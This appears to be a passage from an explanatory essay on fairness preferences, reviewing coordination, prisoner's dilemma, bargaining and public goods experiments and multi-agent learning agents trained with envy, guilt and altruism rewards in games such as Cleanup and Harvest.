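Coordination can also fail when there is no inequality. Crawford and colleagues asked pairs of players to choose the same slice of a pie cut into three, with the bottom slice in a different colour. When every slice paid both players $5, 94% chose the bottom one and the coordination rate was 89%. When the other two slices paid both players $6, the coordination rate fell to 35%. The extra dollar drew people away from the only slice they could both single out. Van Elten and Penczynski found coordination rates of 44% and 43% in the same two games, but they had added a symbol to each slice, including a dollar sign, which gave players another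 label to notice. Even so, the share choosing the bottom slice fell from 55% to about a quarter.

The main rival explanation is level-k reasoning, in which people think only a few steps ahead about each other. A level-0 player acts on instinct, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, and a level-2 player chooses the best response to level 1. Suppose that in the unequal games a level-0 player goes for their own favourite with probability *p*, a little over one half. In the ten-cent game, a level-1 player 1 expects 5*p* from choosing X and 5.1(1 − *p*) from choosing Y, and so gives way if

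p > 5.1 / 10.1 ≈ 0.505.

With a $1 difference, the threshold is 6/11, or about 0.545. If *p* is 0.52, level-1 players choose the option that favors their partner when the difference is ten cents and the option that favors themselves when it is a dollar, as most people did. Level-2 players expect this and do the opposite, so two players coordinate only if they are at different levels. If 70% of people are at level 1 and 30% at level 2, the coordination rate is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%, close to the observed 38% to 47%.

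The model fits well, but it produces the switch from giving way to holding out only when *p* lies in a narrow range, and the German students showed no such switch. It also predicts that everyone will choose X when payoffs are equal, but not everyone does. And it can't explain why higher stakes helped in the equal-payoff games, because multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change its predictions.

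Team reasoning explains coordination better when payoffs are equal. A player who reasons this way asks "What should we do?" and follows whatever rule would work if both players followed it. For two people choosing between X and Y, one such rule is "choose the one that stands out." This rule would work just as well with unequal payoffs, so team reasoning can explain why people fail to coordinate in those games only if they stop using it when their interests conflict.

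Van Elten and Penczynski found signs that unequal payoffs make people miss a shared solution. Their students played in teams of two, and each wrote a suggested choice and a justification for their teammate to read before the final decision, which gave them a reason to explain their thinking properly. Research assistants classified 851 messages. In the equal-payoff game with X and Y, 47 of 105 messages proposed using the label to coordinate, compared with at most 6 of more than 100 in each unequal game. In the unequal games, most of the messages that considered the other side's thinking assumed that people would instinctively go for their own higher payoff. One student in the slightly unequal game argued that anyone could give in over four cents and that the other team would think so too, so it was safe to pick the better-paying letter.

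These messages are the best evidence for the rival explanation. But the assistants were looking for level-k and team reasoning and had no separate category for a dislike of unequal pay, so some students may have had that motive without it showing up in the results.

### What would tell them apart

The clearest test would be to let one player choose after seeing the other's choice. Someone who had merely guessed wrong before would now match, because they would earn more by matching, but someone who couldn't stand earning less than the other player would still refuse. We can't tell these two people apart in the simultaneous games, since both get nothing.

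Adding an equal outcome is a less direct test. Isoni and colleagues describe an experiment by Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden in which players had to match on one of three options. Two paid (10, 9) and (9, 10). Only 5.6% of players chose the third when it paid (9, 8), but 69% chose it when it paid (9, 9). Equality clearly attracted people, even though the equal option had a lower total payoff than either of the others.

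Inequity aversion could be part of the reason. Player 1 gets 9 from both (9, 10) and (9, 9), so a selfish player 1 is indifferent between them, while one with any envy prefers (9, 9). But with β below 1, player 1 still likes (10, 9) best. Player 1 would choose (9, 9) only if they thought the two players were most likely to coordinate on it, and a player who doesn't care about fairness could think that too. Making the third option equal also raised player 2's payoff, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of equality. The equal option wasn't a dependable solution either, because if 69% of people in each role choose it, both players in a pair choose it only about 48% of the time.

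### When cooperating pays one player more

The evidence that people respond to the inequality itself is better in the prisoner's dilemma. Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud (2007), in *Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, had pairs of students play the game for 40 rounds. In some pairs both players had low payoffs, in some both had high payoffs, and in some one player had low payoffs and the other had high payoffs. A player who cooperated with a defector always got 0.

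| Pair | Both cooperate | Both defect | Defecting on a cooperator | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 8, 8 | 4, 4 | 12 | 70% |
| Both high | 12, 12 | 6, 6 | 18 | 59% |
| One high, one low | 12, 8 | 6, 4 | 18 for high, 12 for low | 39% |

Mixed pairs cooperated much less than equal pairs, even though each player in a mixed pair had the same payoffs as someone in an equal pair. Only one of the nine mixed pairs kept up mutual cooperation for more than 20 rounds in a row, compared with 11 of the 18 equal pairs. Players who looked only at their own payoffs, and expected their partners to do the same, would have had no reason to behave differently in the two kinds of pairs.

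Inequity aversion predicts this drop. Take a player who is sure that the partner will cooperate and who thinks about a single round. In either kind of equal pair, the player cooperates if β (guilt) is at least 1/3. In a mixed pair, the high earner needs a β of at least 3/7, or about 0.43, because cooperating still leaves them 4 ahead. The low earner values cooperating at 8 − 4α and defecting at 12 − 12β, and so cooperates only if

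β ≥ (1 + α) / 3.

That is 0.5 for a player with α = 0.5. With α = 1 it is 0.67, more guilt than anyone has in Fehr and Schmidt's distribution. The low earner should therefore usually be harder to keep cooperating than the high earner.

The experiment supports this only weakly. Low earners cooperated in 37% of rounds and high earners in 41%. After a round of mutual cooperation, the low earner alone defected nine times and the high earner alone twice, but those nine defections came from four pairs. After mutual defection, high earners tried cooperating 28 times and low earners 11 times, but the difference wasn't statistically significant when Beckenkamp and colleagues compared pairs.

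Older studies mostly point the same way. Sheposh and Gallo (1973) tripled one player's payoffs and found that low earners cooperated 25% of the time and high earners 37%, a significant difference. Croson (1999) found less cooperation in the unequal game but no significant difference between the players. McKeown, Gahagan and Tedeschi (1967) used a game in which mutual cooperation paid both players the same, though one had worse payoffs otherwise, and found that people cooperated more in the weaker position. Their opponent was programmed, but this is what one would expect if low earners defect because cooperating leaves them behind.

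Talley (1974) varied whether players knew each other's payoffs. Knowing them increased cooperation when the payoffs were equal and reduced it when they were unequal, mainly because low earners cooperated less. This is some of the strongest evidence for a fairness motive, because people can't resent a gap they don't know about. Hiding the partner's payoffs did not improve coordination in the disc experiment, where the difficulty seems to have been guessing what the other player would do.

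A low earner who defects may still be willing to cooperate. In Beckenkamp and colleagues' mixed pairs, both players average 9 per round if the high earner always cooperates and the low earner defects every fourth round. The low earner can see this defection as a fair correction of an arbitrary disadvantage, but a high earner who takes steady mutual cooperation as the norm sees it as cheating, and punishing it may end the cooperation altogether.

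None of the nine mixed pairs found this pattern. One settled into taking turns at defecting, which gave the high earner an average of 9 and the low earner 6. Steady cooperation would have given them 12 and 8. In Murnighan and King (1992), players who could send each other messages did better. Some worked out schemes in which the low earner defected regularly and the high earner tolerated it, and these schemes were stable once in place. Without messages, cooperation was rare. In most of the study's games, however, alternating paid at least one player more than steady cooperation did, so the players had more to gain from finding such a scheme.

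## When people hold different fairness rules and punish by them

In the unequal prisoner's dilemmas, the experimenters simply gave some players higher payoffs. People often have better grounds for wanting a larger share, such as having done more of the work, but they don't always agree on whether those grounds count. One business partner may want to split the profits equally while the other wants to split them in proportion to what each put in. Researchers call equal sharing the equality rule and sharing by contribution the equity rule. The Fehr-Schmidt function uses the equality rule.

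### Two fair-minded people and €20

Suppose Anna and Ben earn €20 together, €16 from Anna's work and €4 from Ben's. They get the money only if they agree on how to divide it. Anna follows the equity rule and thinks she should get €16. Ben follows the equality rule and thinks he should get €10. They can't both get what they consider fair, so whether they reach an agreement depends on how much less each will accept.

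Winter, Rauhut and Helbing (2012), in *How Norms Can Generate Conflict*, model this with a simple utility function. A person who receives *x* and thinks *N* would be fair values the deal at

U = x − k · max(N − x, 0).

The weight *k* is the person's commitment to the rule. Nobody in this model minds getting more than their fair share. If failing to reach a deal is worth zero, the person accepts any *x* of at least *kN*/(1 + *k*). When *N* is half the money, this is the same threshold as in the Fehr-Schmidt function with *k* equal to 2α, but here *N* can take other values.

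| Commitment (*k*) of both | Least Anna accepts | Least Ben accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | €5.33 | €3.33 | Each would accept the other's idea of a fair split |
| 1 | €8.00 | €5.00 | Anna would accept €10, but Ben would refuse €4 |
| 2 | €10.67 | €6.67 | Each refuses the other's fair split, but a compromise exists |
| 4 | €12.80 | €8.00 | No split is acceptable to both |

At *k* = 2, they could still settle on €12 for Anna and €8 for Ben. At *k* = 4, the two minimums add up to €20.80, more than the €20 they have. If Anna and Ben followed the same rule, their fair shares would add up to €20, and some split would be acceptable to both however strongly they felt.

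The size of the gap in contributions also matters. If Anna brought in a fraction *e* of the money, with *e* above one half, and both are equally committed, they have no acceptable split once *k* exceeds 1/(*e* − ½). This threshold is 3.3 in the example. It would be 20 if Anna had brought in €11, and it reaches its minimum of 2 if she brought in everything.

These are high levels of commitment. If people cared about either rule as much as Fehr and Schmidt assume they care about equality, only 4% of pairs in Anna and Ben's position would have no split that both accept. So the model predicts that most such pairs will agree, provided each person knows what the other will accept.

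Birkeland and Tungodden (2013), in *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, are more pessimistic. In their main example, a person who considers a share *s* fair values a share *x* at x − w(x − s)², where *w* is the weight on fairness. Because the difference is squared, small departures from the fair share lower the value only slightly, while large ones lower it a lot. One person produces four times as much as the other, but the other's goods sell for twelve times the price and bring in three quarters of the money. The more productive person thinks prices are luck and claims four fifths of the money, to match their share of production. The other thinks people should keep what their work earned and claims three quarters. With *w* = 8 for both, they need at least 54% and 50% of the money, respectively. These minimums add up to more than 100%, so they can't agree.

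Birkeland and Tungodden consider this weight realistic because two earlier studies estimated averages of 6.0 and 7.7. But the example is close to the point where a deal becomes possible. By the same formula, the pair would still have no deal at a weight of 7.7, while at 6.0 they would need only 51% and 47%, which leaves a narrow range of acceptable splits.

Holding firm can also get a person a larger share. When a deal is possible and Nash's solution (the split with the highest product of gains) gives them less than they consider fair, they get more by caring more about fairness or by claiming that a larger share is fair. Each side therefore has a reason to insist on its principles, but if both insist too much, no deal is possible.

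In an experiment that Birkeland and Tungodden describe, people typed text for pay and then bargained in pairs over their combined earnings, which shrank by 4% with each round. All 15 pairs with the same output and pay per word split the money equally. Of the 97 pairs that differed in output or pay per word, 51% split it unequally. Twenty-two of the 97 took more than five rounds, compared with one of the 15 identical pairs, and so lost at least 18% of the money. Different contributions seem to have caused delay, though 15 pairs is a small comparison group.

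### How common each rule is

Winter and colleagues tested their model with an ultimatum game over money the players had earned. Five days beforehand, they sent 92 students in Leipzig a seven-page article about Westminster Palace. In the laboratory, the students answered 20 questions about it, earning €1 for each correct answer, and a computer paired them at random and pooled each pair's earnings. For every amount their partner might have contributed, all the students stated what they would offer as proposer and the least they would accept as responder. They made these choices before learning their role or their partner's earnings.

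These answers show which rule a person follows. Someone who follows equality offers about half regardless of who contributed what, while someone who follows equity offers more when the partner has contributed more.

| Type | Behaviour | Proposers | Responders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Offers or demands about half | 54% | 52% |
| Equity | Offers or demands more for a larger contribution | 39% | 25% |
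| Egoistic | Offers or accepts very little | 3% | 20% |
| Cherry picker | Follows equity after contributing more and equality after contributing less | 3% | 3% |

Nearly all the proposers followed one of the two fairness rules. Very few people switched between rules to suit themselves, so most of the disagreement looks sincere. However, the students answered for every possible contribution in one sitting, which may have made them more consistent than they would be in a real dispute.

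To find out how often such people would fail to agree, Winter and colleagues compared each student's offers with every other student's demands. Responders rejected 39% of offers from proposers who followed the other fairness rule and 32% of offers from proposers who followed the same one. The difference came entirely from proposers who followed equality. Responders who followed equity rejected 44% of these proposers' offers, while those who followed equality rejected 31%. Proposers who followed equity did about equally badly with both kinds of responder.

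Students who followed the same rule were therefore much less certain to agree than the model implies. They didn't know each other's minimums, and some proposers offered less than their own rule called for. The gap in contributions mattered more than whether the two shared a rule. The estimated rejection rate was 55% when one had contributed almost everything and 25% when they had contributed similar amounts, since both rules then recommend roughly the same split.

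### Punishing by a rule

Groups can usually enforce a rule by milder means than destroying the whole sum, and economists study these with the public goods game with punishment. Reuben and Riedl, in *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, used a version in which the same three people play ten rounds. Each player starts a round with 20 points and decides how many to contribute. Every contributed point gives half a point to each of the three, so the contributor loses half a point and the group gains half a point. The players then see what everyone contributed and can spend points to punish each other. Each point spent takes 3 points from the target.

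Players who are all alike can easily agree that anyone who gives less than the others deserves punishment, but if one of them is richer or benefits more, it's less obvious what that player owes. Reuben and Riedl asked 225 students, acting as neutral arbitrators, what each player should contribute. Other students then played the game, some with punishment and some without.

| Group | Judges who thought everyone should give the maximum | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
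|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | 59% | 4.2 | 16.2 |
| One has 40 points but can give only 20 | 50% | 6.8 (others), 9.4 (richer) | 15.7 (others), 15.3 (richer) |
| One has 40 points and can give them all | 39% | 7.5 (others), 9.1 (richer) | 15.4 (others), 28.3 (richer) |
| One gets 0.75 per contributed point | 31% | 8.6 (others), 9.9 (high benefit) | 12.2 (others), 14.6 (high benefit) |

The judges disagreed most when benefits were unequal. If everyone contributes 20 in that game, the high-benefit player earns 45 and the others earn 30 each. If the low-benefit players contribute only 10 each while the high-benefit player still contributes 20, all three earn 30. The equal-earnings rule lowers the high-benefit player's earnings by 15 without raising the others', yet a low-benefit player with any envy prefers it. When Reuben and Riedl asked what would be fair if one member had already given less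 than the maximum, 29% of answers followed equal earnings, 24% made contributions proportional to benefits and 16% made them equal. Most of the other answers fitted none of the rules the researchers had considered.

The judges' views had little influence on players who couldn't punish. In all four kinds of group, contributions fell steadily over the ten rounds when players couldn't punish. When they could, contributions did not decline, and in about 40% of groups every member contributed fully in at least half of the rounds.

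Reuben and Riedl also inferred which rule people enforced in the remaining groups from the ratio of contributions that best explained who punished whom. When the richer player could give only 20 points, both richer and poorer players punished as if everyone should give the same amount. The poorer players accepted this even though the richer one ended up earning almost twice as much, so they weren't just trying to equalize payoffs. When the richer player could give all 40 points, both sides punished as if that player should give twice as much as the others.

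When players benefited unequally, each type punished by a rule that favoured it. High-benefit players punished others for giving less than they themselves gave, while low-benefit players punished as if the high-benefit player should give twice as much. The evidence for this split is thin, however. It comes from only six groups, and the low-benefit players' apparent rule moves towards equal contributions when the analysis includes the four groups that reached full contribution.

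### When punishment starts a feud

A player punished for breaking a rule they never accepted may see the punishment as an unprovoked attack and retaliate. Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012), in *Normative conflicts and feuds*, define a feud as a series of retaliatory punishments. They compared public goods groups whose members benefited equally with groups whose members benefited unequally. Punishment was much more likely to provoke counter-punishment, and so start a feud, when benefits were unequal. The possibility of a feud helped to sustain cooperation, but feuding cost the players everything they gained from cooperating more.

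Reuben and Riedl's payoffs show how this can happen. If one player gives another a punishment point and gets one in return, their combined earnings fall by 8 points. In a group with unequal benefits, each extra point contributed raises the group's total earnings by only 0.75 points, so the players would have to contribute almost 11 more points to offset that loss.

Other people may not try to stop players from retaliating against punishment. Nicklisch and Wolff (2010) ran a public goods game with several stages of punishment and asked bystanders for their opinions. Players began to retaliate in the later stages, and bystanders favoured retaliation when the original punishment had been harsh. Players and bystanders judged behaviour by the same strict rule, that everyone should contribute fully, so people can retaliate even when they agree on how much everyone should contribute.

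### Groups that disagree and cooperate anyway

Groups with unequal benefits differ from equal groups in more than their views on fairness. For example, their members may find the game more confusing or have more trouble coordinating. In *Heterogeneous groups cooperate in public good problems despite normative disagreements*, Otten, Buskens and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of disagreement by giving every group the same unequal benefits and changing only who played with whom.

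They asked 192 students what low-benefit and high-benefit players ought to contribute, before telling them which they would be. Three answers were especially popular, with about 20% of the students choosing each:

- everyone gives 20;
- the high-benefit player gives 20 and the others give 10, which equalizes earnings;
- the high-benefit player gives 15 and the others give 10, a compromise.

Otten and colleagues then sorted the students into 64 groups of three. In some groups, all three had similar views, and in others, one person disagreed with the other two. Every group played ten rounds of Reuben and Riedl's game with punishment.

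Disagreement did not visibly lower contributions. Groups that agreed contributed an average of 13.6 points per person, and groups that disagreed contributed 14.2. With so few groups, the comparison isn't very precise. Given the standard error, disagreement could have lowered contributions by about 1.4 points or raised them by 2.6, so a small harm remains possible but a large one is unlikely.

Two thirds of the students who began by supporting equal contributions or equal earnings still supported the same rule after ten rounds, so most hadn't changed their minds to fit in with their groups. But they didn't punish people for following the other rule. Group members hardly punished low-benefit players who gave at least 10 points, even though many thought those players should give more. They did punish high-benefit players who gave 10, because neither rule allowed that. Asked afterwards, the students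 said it was inappropriate to punish a contribution that fitted a reasonable rule, even if they supported a different one.

Groups whose members thought, on average, that people should contribute more did contribute more, with an average correlation of 0.66 over the ten rounds. Unequal groups may therefore contribute less partly because many of their members think people should contribute less. Otten and colleagues also found little sign of self-serving views, since high-benefit and low-benefit players gave similar answers before and after the game. This counts against the idea that people in Reuben and Riedl's groups adopted whichever rule suited them.

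These results are compatible with the feuds. Otten and colleagues didn't reveal who had punished whom, so that players couldn't take revenge on whoever had punished them. They also didn't tell players what others in the group considered fair, and they acknowledge that disagreement might have done more damage if they had. Disagreement probably does little harm while people tolerate each other's rules and can't easily retaliate, but much more once one punishment leads to another. However, the experiments differ in other ways too, so a direct test would have to vary both disagreement and the chance to retaliate.

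A small disagreement also does more damage when people are dividing a sum than in a public goods game. Anna and Ben lose all €20 if their minimums are 80 cents too far apart. A public goods group whose members aim for different contributions still earns most of what it could have, as long as nobody starts punishing. People with the same views on fairness could therefore do badly at dividing a sum but well in a public goods game.

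### What talking changes

None of these players could discuss what they should do. Gangadharan, Nikiforakis and Villeval (2015), in *Normative conflict and the limits of self-governance in heterogeneous populations*, tested whether talking helps, using groups of six over 20 rounds. In equal groups, each contributed point returned 0.3 points to every member. In unequal groups, it returned 0.4 to the three students who had done better on an earlier test and 0.2 to the other three. Some groups could chat before rounds 1, 6, 11 and 16. After contributing, members could reward each other instead of punishing, with each reward worth three times what it cost the giver.

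| Group | Contribution, no chat | Contribution, chat | Earnings, no chat | Earnings, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal benefits | 5.4 | 19.6 | 25.6 | 46.4 |
| Unequal benefits | 7.0 | 14.0 | 27.0 | 39.5 |

Chat helped both kinds of group, but it helped the equal ones more. All six equal groups agreed to contribute everything. Of the 17 unequal groups that could chat, 16 settled on a rule and kept to it, but only four chose full contribution. Six chose contributions of 20 from high-benefit members and 5 from the others, which equalizes earnings before rewards. The other six chose other rules, usually compromises. In the one group that failed, contributions collapsed after round 14.

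Low-benefit members had a material reason to resist full contribution. Before rewards, full contribution gives each of them 24 points and each high-benefit member 48, while the 20-and-5 rule gives everyone 30. Under that rule, each low-benefit member earns 6 more points, although the group as a whole earns 36 fewer.

Groups could have contributed fully and had high-benefit members compensate the others through rewards. They rarely discussed this, and low-benefit members received slightly fewer rewards than high-benefit members did. Gangadharan and colleagues treat this as a missed chance to resolve the conflict. But compensation wouldn't have helped groups that insisted on equal earnings, because the experiment capped how many rewards a person could give and receive. Within those caps, members with equal earnings could get at most about 43 points each, whether the group contributed fully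 and compensated or used the 20-and-5 rule and rewarded everybody. Compensation would have made more difference in the four groups that contributed fully, where high-benefit members typically earned 58 to 61 points and the others 30 to 37.

The experiment shows that people with conflicting interests can usually agree on a rule if they can discuss it. It doesn't show whether talking would prevent feuds, because nobody could punish. Gangadharan and colleagues contrast this agreement with the feud experiment, where high-benefit players tried to enforce full contribution and low-benefit players tried to enforce equality.

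After the game, the students still disagreed about what was fair. In a questionnaire, low-benefit members of unequal groups rated the idea that everyone should earn about the same at 5.1 out of 7, while high-benefit members rated it at 4.1. Different groups had also settled on different rules. If a group's high-benefit member gave 20 and its low-benefit members gave 5, a group in which everyone gave 20 would see the high-benefit member as exploited and the low-benefit members as free riders.

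## Learning agents rewarded for equality

Groups of people who can talk usually settle on a rule for sharing the work. Learning agents have to find one by trial and error, and those that learn only from their own payoffs often fail. Penalties for envy and guilt can help, but in a game that lasts hundreds of steps, the designer has to choose whether agents compare the payoffs they just received, those they have received recently, or those they are about to receive. This choice has made a large difference to the results.

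### Early inequity-averse learners

Researchers built learners of this kind well before deep reinforcement learning. In *Social Agents Playing a Periodical Policy*, Nowé, Parent and Verbeeck (2001) studied competing agents whose group does only as well as its poorest member. The agents learned to equalize their payoffs, and turn-taking emerged as a side effect, both in simple one-step games and in a job-scheduling game.

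De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, put the Fehr-Schmidt function directly into learning agents. They extended the ultimatum game to *n* players, who take portions of a sum one after another until the last player gets whatever is left. If anyone rejects the result, nobody gets anything. The player with the smallest share accepts it if it is at least

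α / (αn + n − 1)

of the sum. For two players, this is the familiar threshold α/(1 + 2α). With α = 0.6, the smallest acceptable share is 27% for two players, 16% for three and 0.4% for a hundred. Measured against an equal share, the demand falls from 55% to 38%, so larger groups of equally envious agents tolerate somewhat more inequality. Groups of up to 100 agents learned to reach agreements and keep them.

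In a follow-up, *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game* (2008), de Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls dropped the envy term and tried to teach fairness by example. Pairs of agents divided 10 units, and each agent used a single number as both its offer and the least it would accept. When all the agents were learners, their offers drifted to almost nothing. The drift came from the learning rule, which lowered an agent's number more readily than it raised it, and not from the agents' preferences.

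The researchers then fixed the behaviour of a third of the agents, as examples to the rest, so that they always offered 4.5 and accepted nothing less. The learners still settled on offering about 2, and only about 60% of offers succeeded. The learners began to offer 4.5 once agents could drop a partner who made low offers and link to one of that partner's neighbours. More than 80% of offers then generally succeeded, even in populations of 10,000.

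### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

In these bargaining games, all players receive their payoffs at the same time. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) applies envy and guilt to games where agents move around a map and earn rewards at different times. Comparing rewards one step at a time doesn't work there. Suppose two agents alternate, so that each eats an apple worth 1 every ten steps. They earn the same amount, but whichever one has just eaten is ahead by 1 at that step and incurs a guilt penalty of β, the same penalty it would incur if the other agent never ate.

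Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running rewards, in which older rewards gradually fade. Agent *i*'s running reward at step *t* is

eᵢ(t) = γλ · eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t),

where rᵢ(t) is the reward at that step, γ is the discount factor and λ controls how quickly old rewards fade. In a group of *N* agents, each one learns from

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0).

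This is the Fehr-Schmidt function with running rewards in the two penalty terms. The agent's own reward still counts only once, at the step when it arrives. Every agent can see everyone's running reward.

If γλ is 0.95, for example, an apple counts as 1 when the agent eats it and as 0.6 ten steps later. The two alternating agents now lose about 2.6β per apple to guilt. An agent whose partner never eats loses 20β per apple, because the penalty recurs at every step until the gap fades. Guilt based on the running reward is therefore larger when a gap lasts than when it soon closes.

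It also means these weights aren't comparable with those economists estimate for people. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. At 20β per apple, the guilt penalty from even this small β would cancel the full value of an apple that an agent ate while its partner had none. In a one-off game, cancelling it would take a β of 1, which Fehr and Schmidt considered implausibly high.

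### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two games, which later researchers have often reused. In both games, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats and sees only a small area of the map around itself.

In Cleanup, the apples grow in a field, and a separate river supplies the water. Waste builds up in the river and slows the growth of apples, until none grow at all. The game starts with the river just past that point, so nobody can earn anything until someone cleans. Cleaning earns nothing, and an agent can't eat apples while it is away at the river. Each agent does best if the others clean, which makes this a public goods problem like the ones people faced in the laboratory.

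Harvest requires restraint instead of work. An eaten apple can grow back only if there are other apples nearby. At each step, the chance of regrowth is 5% with at least three apples within two squares, 2% with two and 0.5% with one. If there are none, the patch never grows back. An agent that eats quickly gains right away, but the whole group bears the loss over the rest of the 1,000-step game.

Agents in both games can also fine each other. A fine reduces the sender's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, so the group loses the value of 51 apples.

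Selfish agents, which had neither envy nor guilt, failed to cooperate in either game. In Cleanup, when all five agents had guilt, two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group's total reward rose well above that of the selfish agents. Envy did not help in this game.

In Harvest, guilt helped slightly and envy helped much more, even when only one agent in five had it. The envious agent fined the others for overharvesting, and they learned to harvest less. The group ate many more apples as a result, but the fines offset much of the gain.

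### Why each game needed a different penalty

Overharvesting or neglecting the river does damage that appears much later, so a learner has trouble connecting the damage to its cause. The envy and guilt penalties apply as soon as one agent gets ahead. To test whether this timing mattered, Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties. The benefit disappeared, both for guilt in Cleanup and for envy in Harvest. The penalties apparently helped by giving the agents an early signal, and not just by making unequal outcomes less valuable.

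In Cleanup, a guilty agent soon learns by trial and error that it can quickly reduce its lead by cleaning the river, since that produces apples for the others to eat. Envy motivates an agent to fine whoever is ahead, but a fine for eating apples doesn't teach the target to clean.

In Harvest, agents should leave certain apples alone. Guilt is a poor guide to this because who is ahead at a given moment depends on where the apples happen to be. Fines are more precise because an envious agent can fine the offender at the time and place of the offence. An agent that learns to avoid these fines may also harvest less.

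The number of guilty agents matters too. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of a large group. Suppose that in the short run a cooperator earns *c*, a defector earns a larger amount *d*, and a fraction *f* of the group cooperates. A guilty defector is ahead of the cooperators only, so its utility is

d − βf(d − c).

Cooperating is better than defecting once *f* is greater than 1/β. In this model, guilt has no effect unless β is above 1, because cooperating doesn't help anyone else in the short run and the agent gives up payoff only to reduce its lead. The running reward can give a small β the effect of a large one, but guilt still works only if enough others already cooperate.

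This dependence makes guilty agents easy to exploit. A guilty agent that cleans while a selfish one eats falls behind, but guilt penalizes only being ahead, so the guilty agent has no reason to fine the free rider or stop working for it. Hughes and colleagues found that guilt sustained cooperation only when it was widespread in the group, which is a serious weakness for an agent that may meet partners trained by someone else.

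Envy can make an agent destroy value for no gain. In a smaller test, Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed the richer agent's uncollected apples. Envious agents pressed it although it earned them nothing, while selfish agents never did. In another version, a guilty agent gave away apples from its own supply.

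Hughes and colleagues chose α and β by trying many values. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, instead tried to estimate a weight from changes in 40 people's happiness after gambles that left a partner with less than expected. Their kind of guilt is different because it penalizes an agent for taking such a gamble, regardless of which of the two earns more.

Agents trained with the estimated weight of 1.118 chose the safe option 46% of the time, compared with 48% for people. Agents without guilt chose it 10% of the time but earned more in total (22.7 per episode, compared with 18.4). However, the standard error of the weight was 7.39, so the data are compatible with almost any value, including zero. The close match could easily be luck, especially since Mehta and Shah trained each version only once.

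### Adding altruism and looking ahead

Envy and guilt only penalize differences. Two agents that earn nothing are perfectly equal, and nothing in either term rewards them for escaping that state together. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, a paper dated 2022 but released in July 2026, replaced the penalties with a function that rises with both agents' payoffs:

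U = [s · own^ρ + (1 − s) · other^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here *s* is the weight on the agent's own payoff, and ρ, which is at most 1, controls how much equality matters. When ρ = 1, the function is a weighted sum of the two payoffs. As ρ approaches 0, it becomes a weighted form of Nash's product, and as ρ falls further, it approaches the lower of the two payoffs. With equal weights, lowering ρ from 1 moves an agent from the utilitarian rule toward the egalitarian one.

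An agent with this function never turns down a deal that benefits both players, so player 2 in the asymmetric concert game would always prefer Bach at (4, 1) to a mismatch. But the players could still disagree. With the values that Wei and colleagues used in Cleanup (*s* = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2), player 1 values Bach at 1.6 and Stravinsky at 2, while player 2 values Bach at 2.7 and Stravinsky at 2. Each would rather go to the other's favourite concert, and if both did, they would miss each other.

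Wei and colleagues also changed which earnings the agents compare. Instead of looking back at running rewards, their agents learn from the rewards that each agent went on to receive after a given step. An agent therefore gets credit for cleaning the river if its partner later eats the apples. The experiments used two agents and compared four kinds of reward:

| What agents learn from | Cleanup: total reward per step | Cleanup: runs in which both clean | Harvest: total reward per step |
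|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0 of 10 | 0.49 |
| Average reward of the group | 0.18 | 0 of 10 | 0.58 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 2 of 10 | 0.43 |
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 9 of 10 | 0.72 |

In a hard version of Cleanup, where the cleaning tool failed half of the time, agents rewarded for altruism or fairness earned more than twice as much as inequity-averse agents. In the ordinary version, both agents cleaned in six out of ten runs with those rewards, compared with three under inequity aversion. Inequity-averse agents reduced the gap in earnings mainly by leaving some apples for the other agent rather than by cleaning more.

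Varying *s* and ρ separately showed that more altruism increased the total amount of cleaning, though extreme altruism left one agent doing most of it. A stronger preference for fairness spread the work and the apples more evenly but hardly changed how much work the pair did.

In Harvest, inequity-averse agents earned less than selfish ones. The selfish agents' earnings were almost equal (0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect equality) because they stripped the map at nearly the same rate. Guilt and envy can't correct overharvesting when everyone does it equally. However, this comparison used a single training seed, and having only two agents gave an envious agent less scope to police a group.

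Wei and colleagues introduced altruism and looking ahead together, so we also can't tell which contributed more to the improvement over inequity aversion. Their agents rarely punished free riders and may therefore be as easy to exploit as agents motivated by guilt.

### Estimating what others earn

All of these agents read each other's rewards directly, which is easy in a simulation but rarely possible outside one. A self-driving car, for example, has no access to the objective that another manufacturer gave its cars. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained agents that could see the others' observations and actions but not their rewards.

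Each agent first learns to predict its own reward from what it saw, what it did and what it saw next. It then applies this model to the other agents' experience to estimate what it would have earned in their place. If it has learned that eating an apple is worth 1, it adds 1 to another agent's estimated running reward whenever that agent eats an apple. The estimates go into the same envy and guilt terms as before.

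The version that worked best with inequity aversion also includes an estimate of what the other agent is about to earn, based on how valuable the first agent would find the other's position. Without this estimate, an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor, even though apples are about to grow for it. The table gives apples per episode for five agents in Cleanup, averaged over eight training runs.

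| What agents learn from | Group total | Worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 248 | 5 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion, estimated rewards and look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 |
| Own reward plus others' average, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 |

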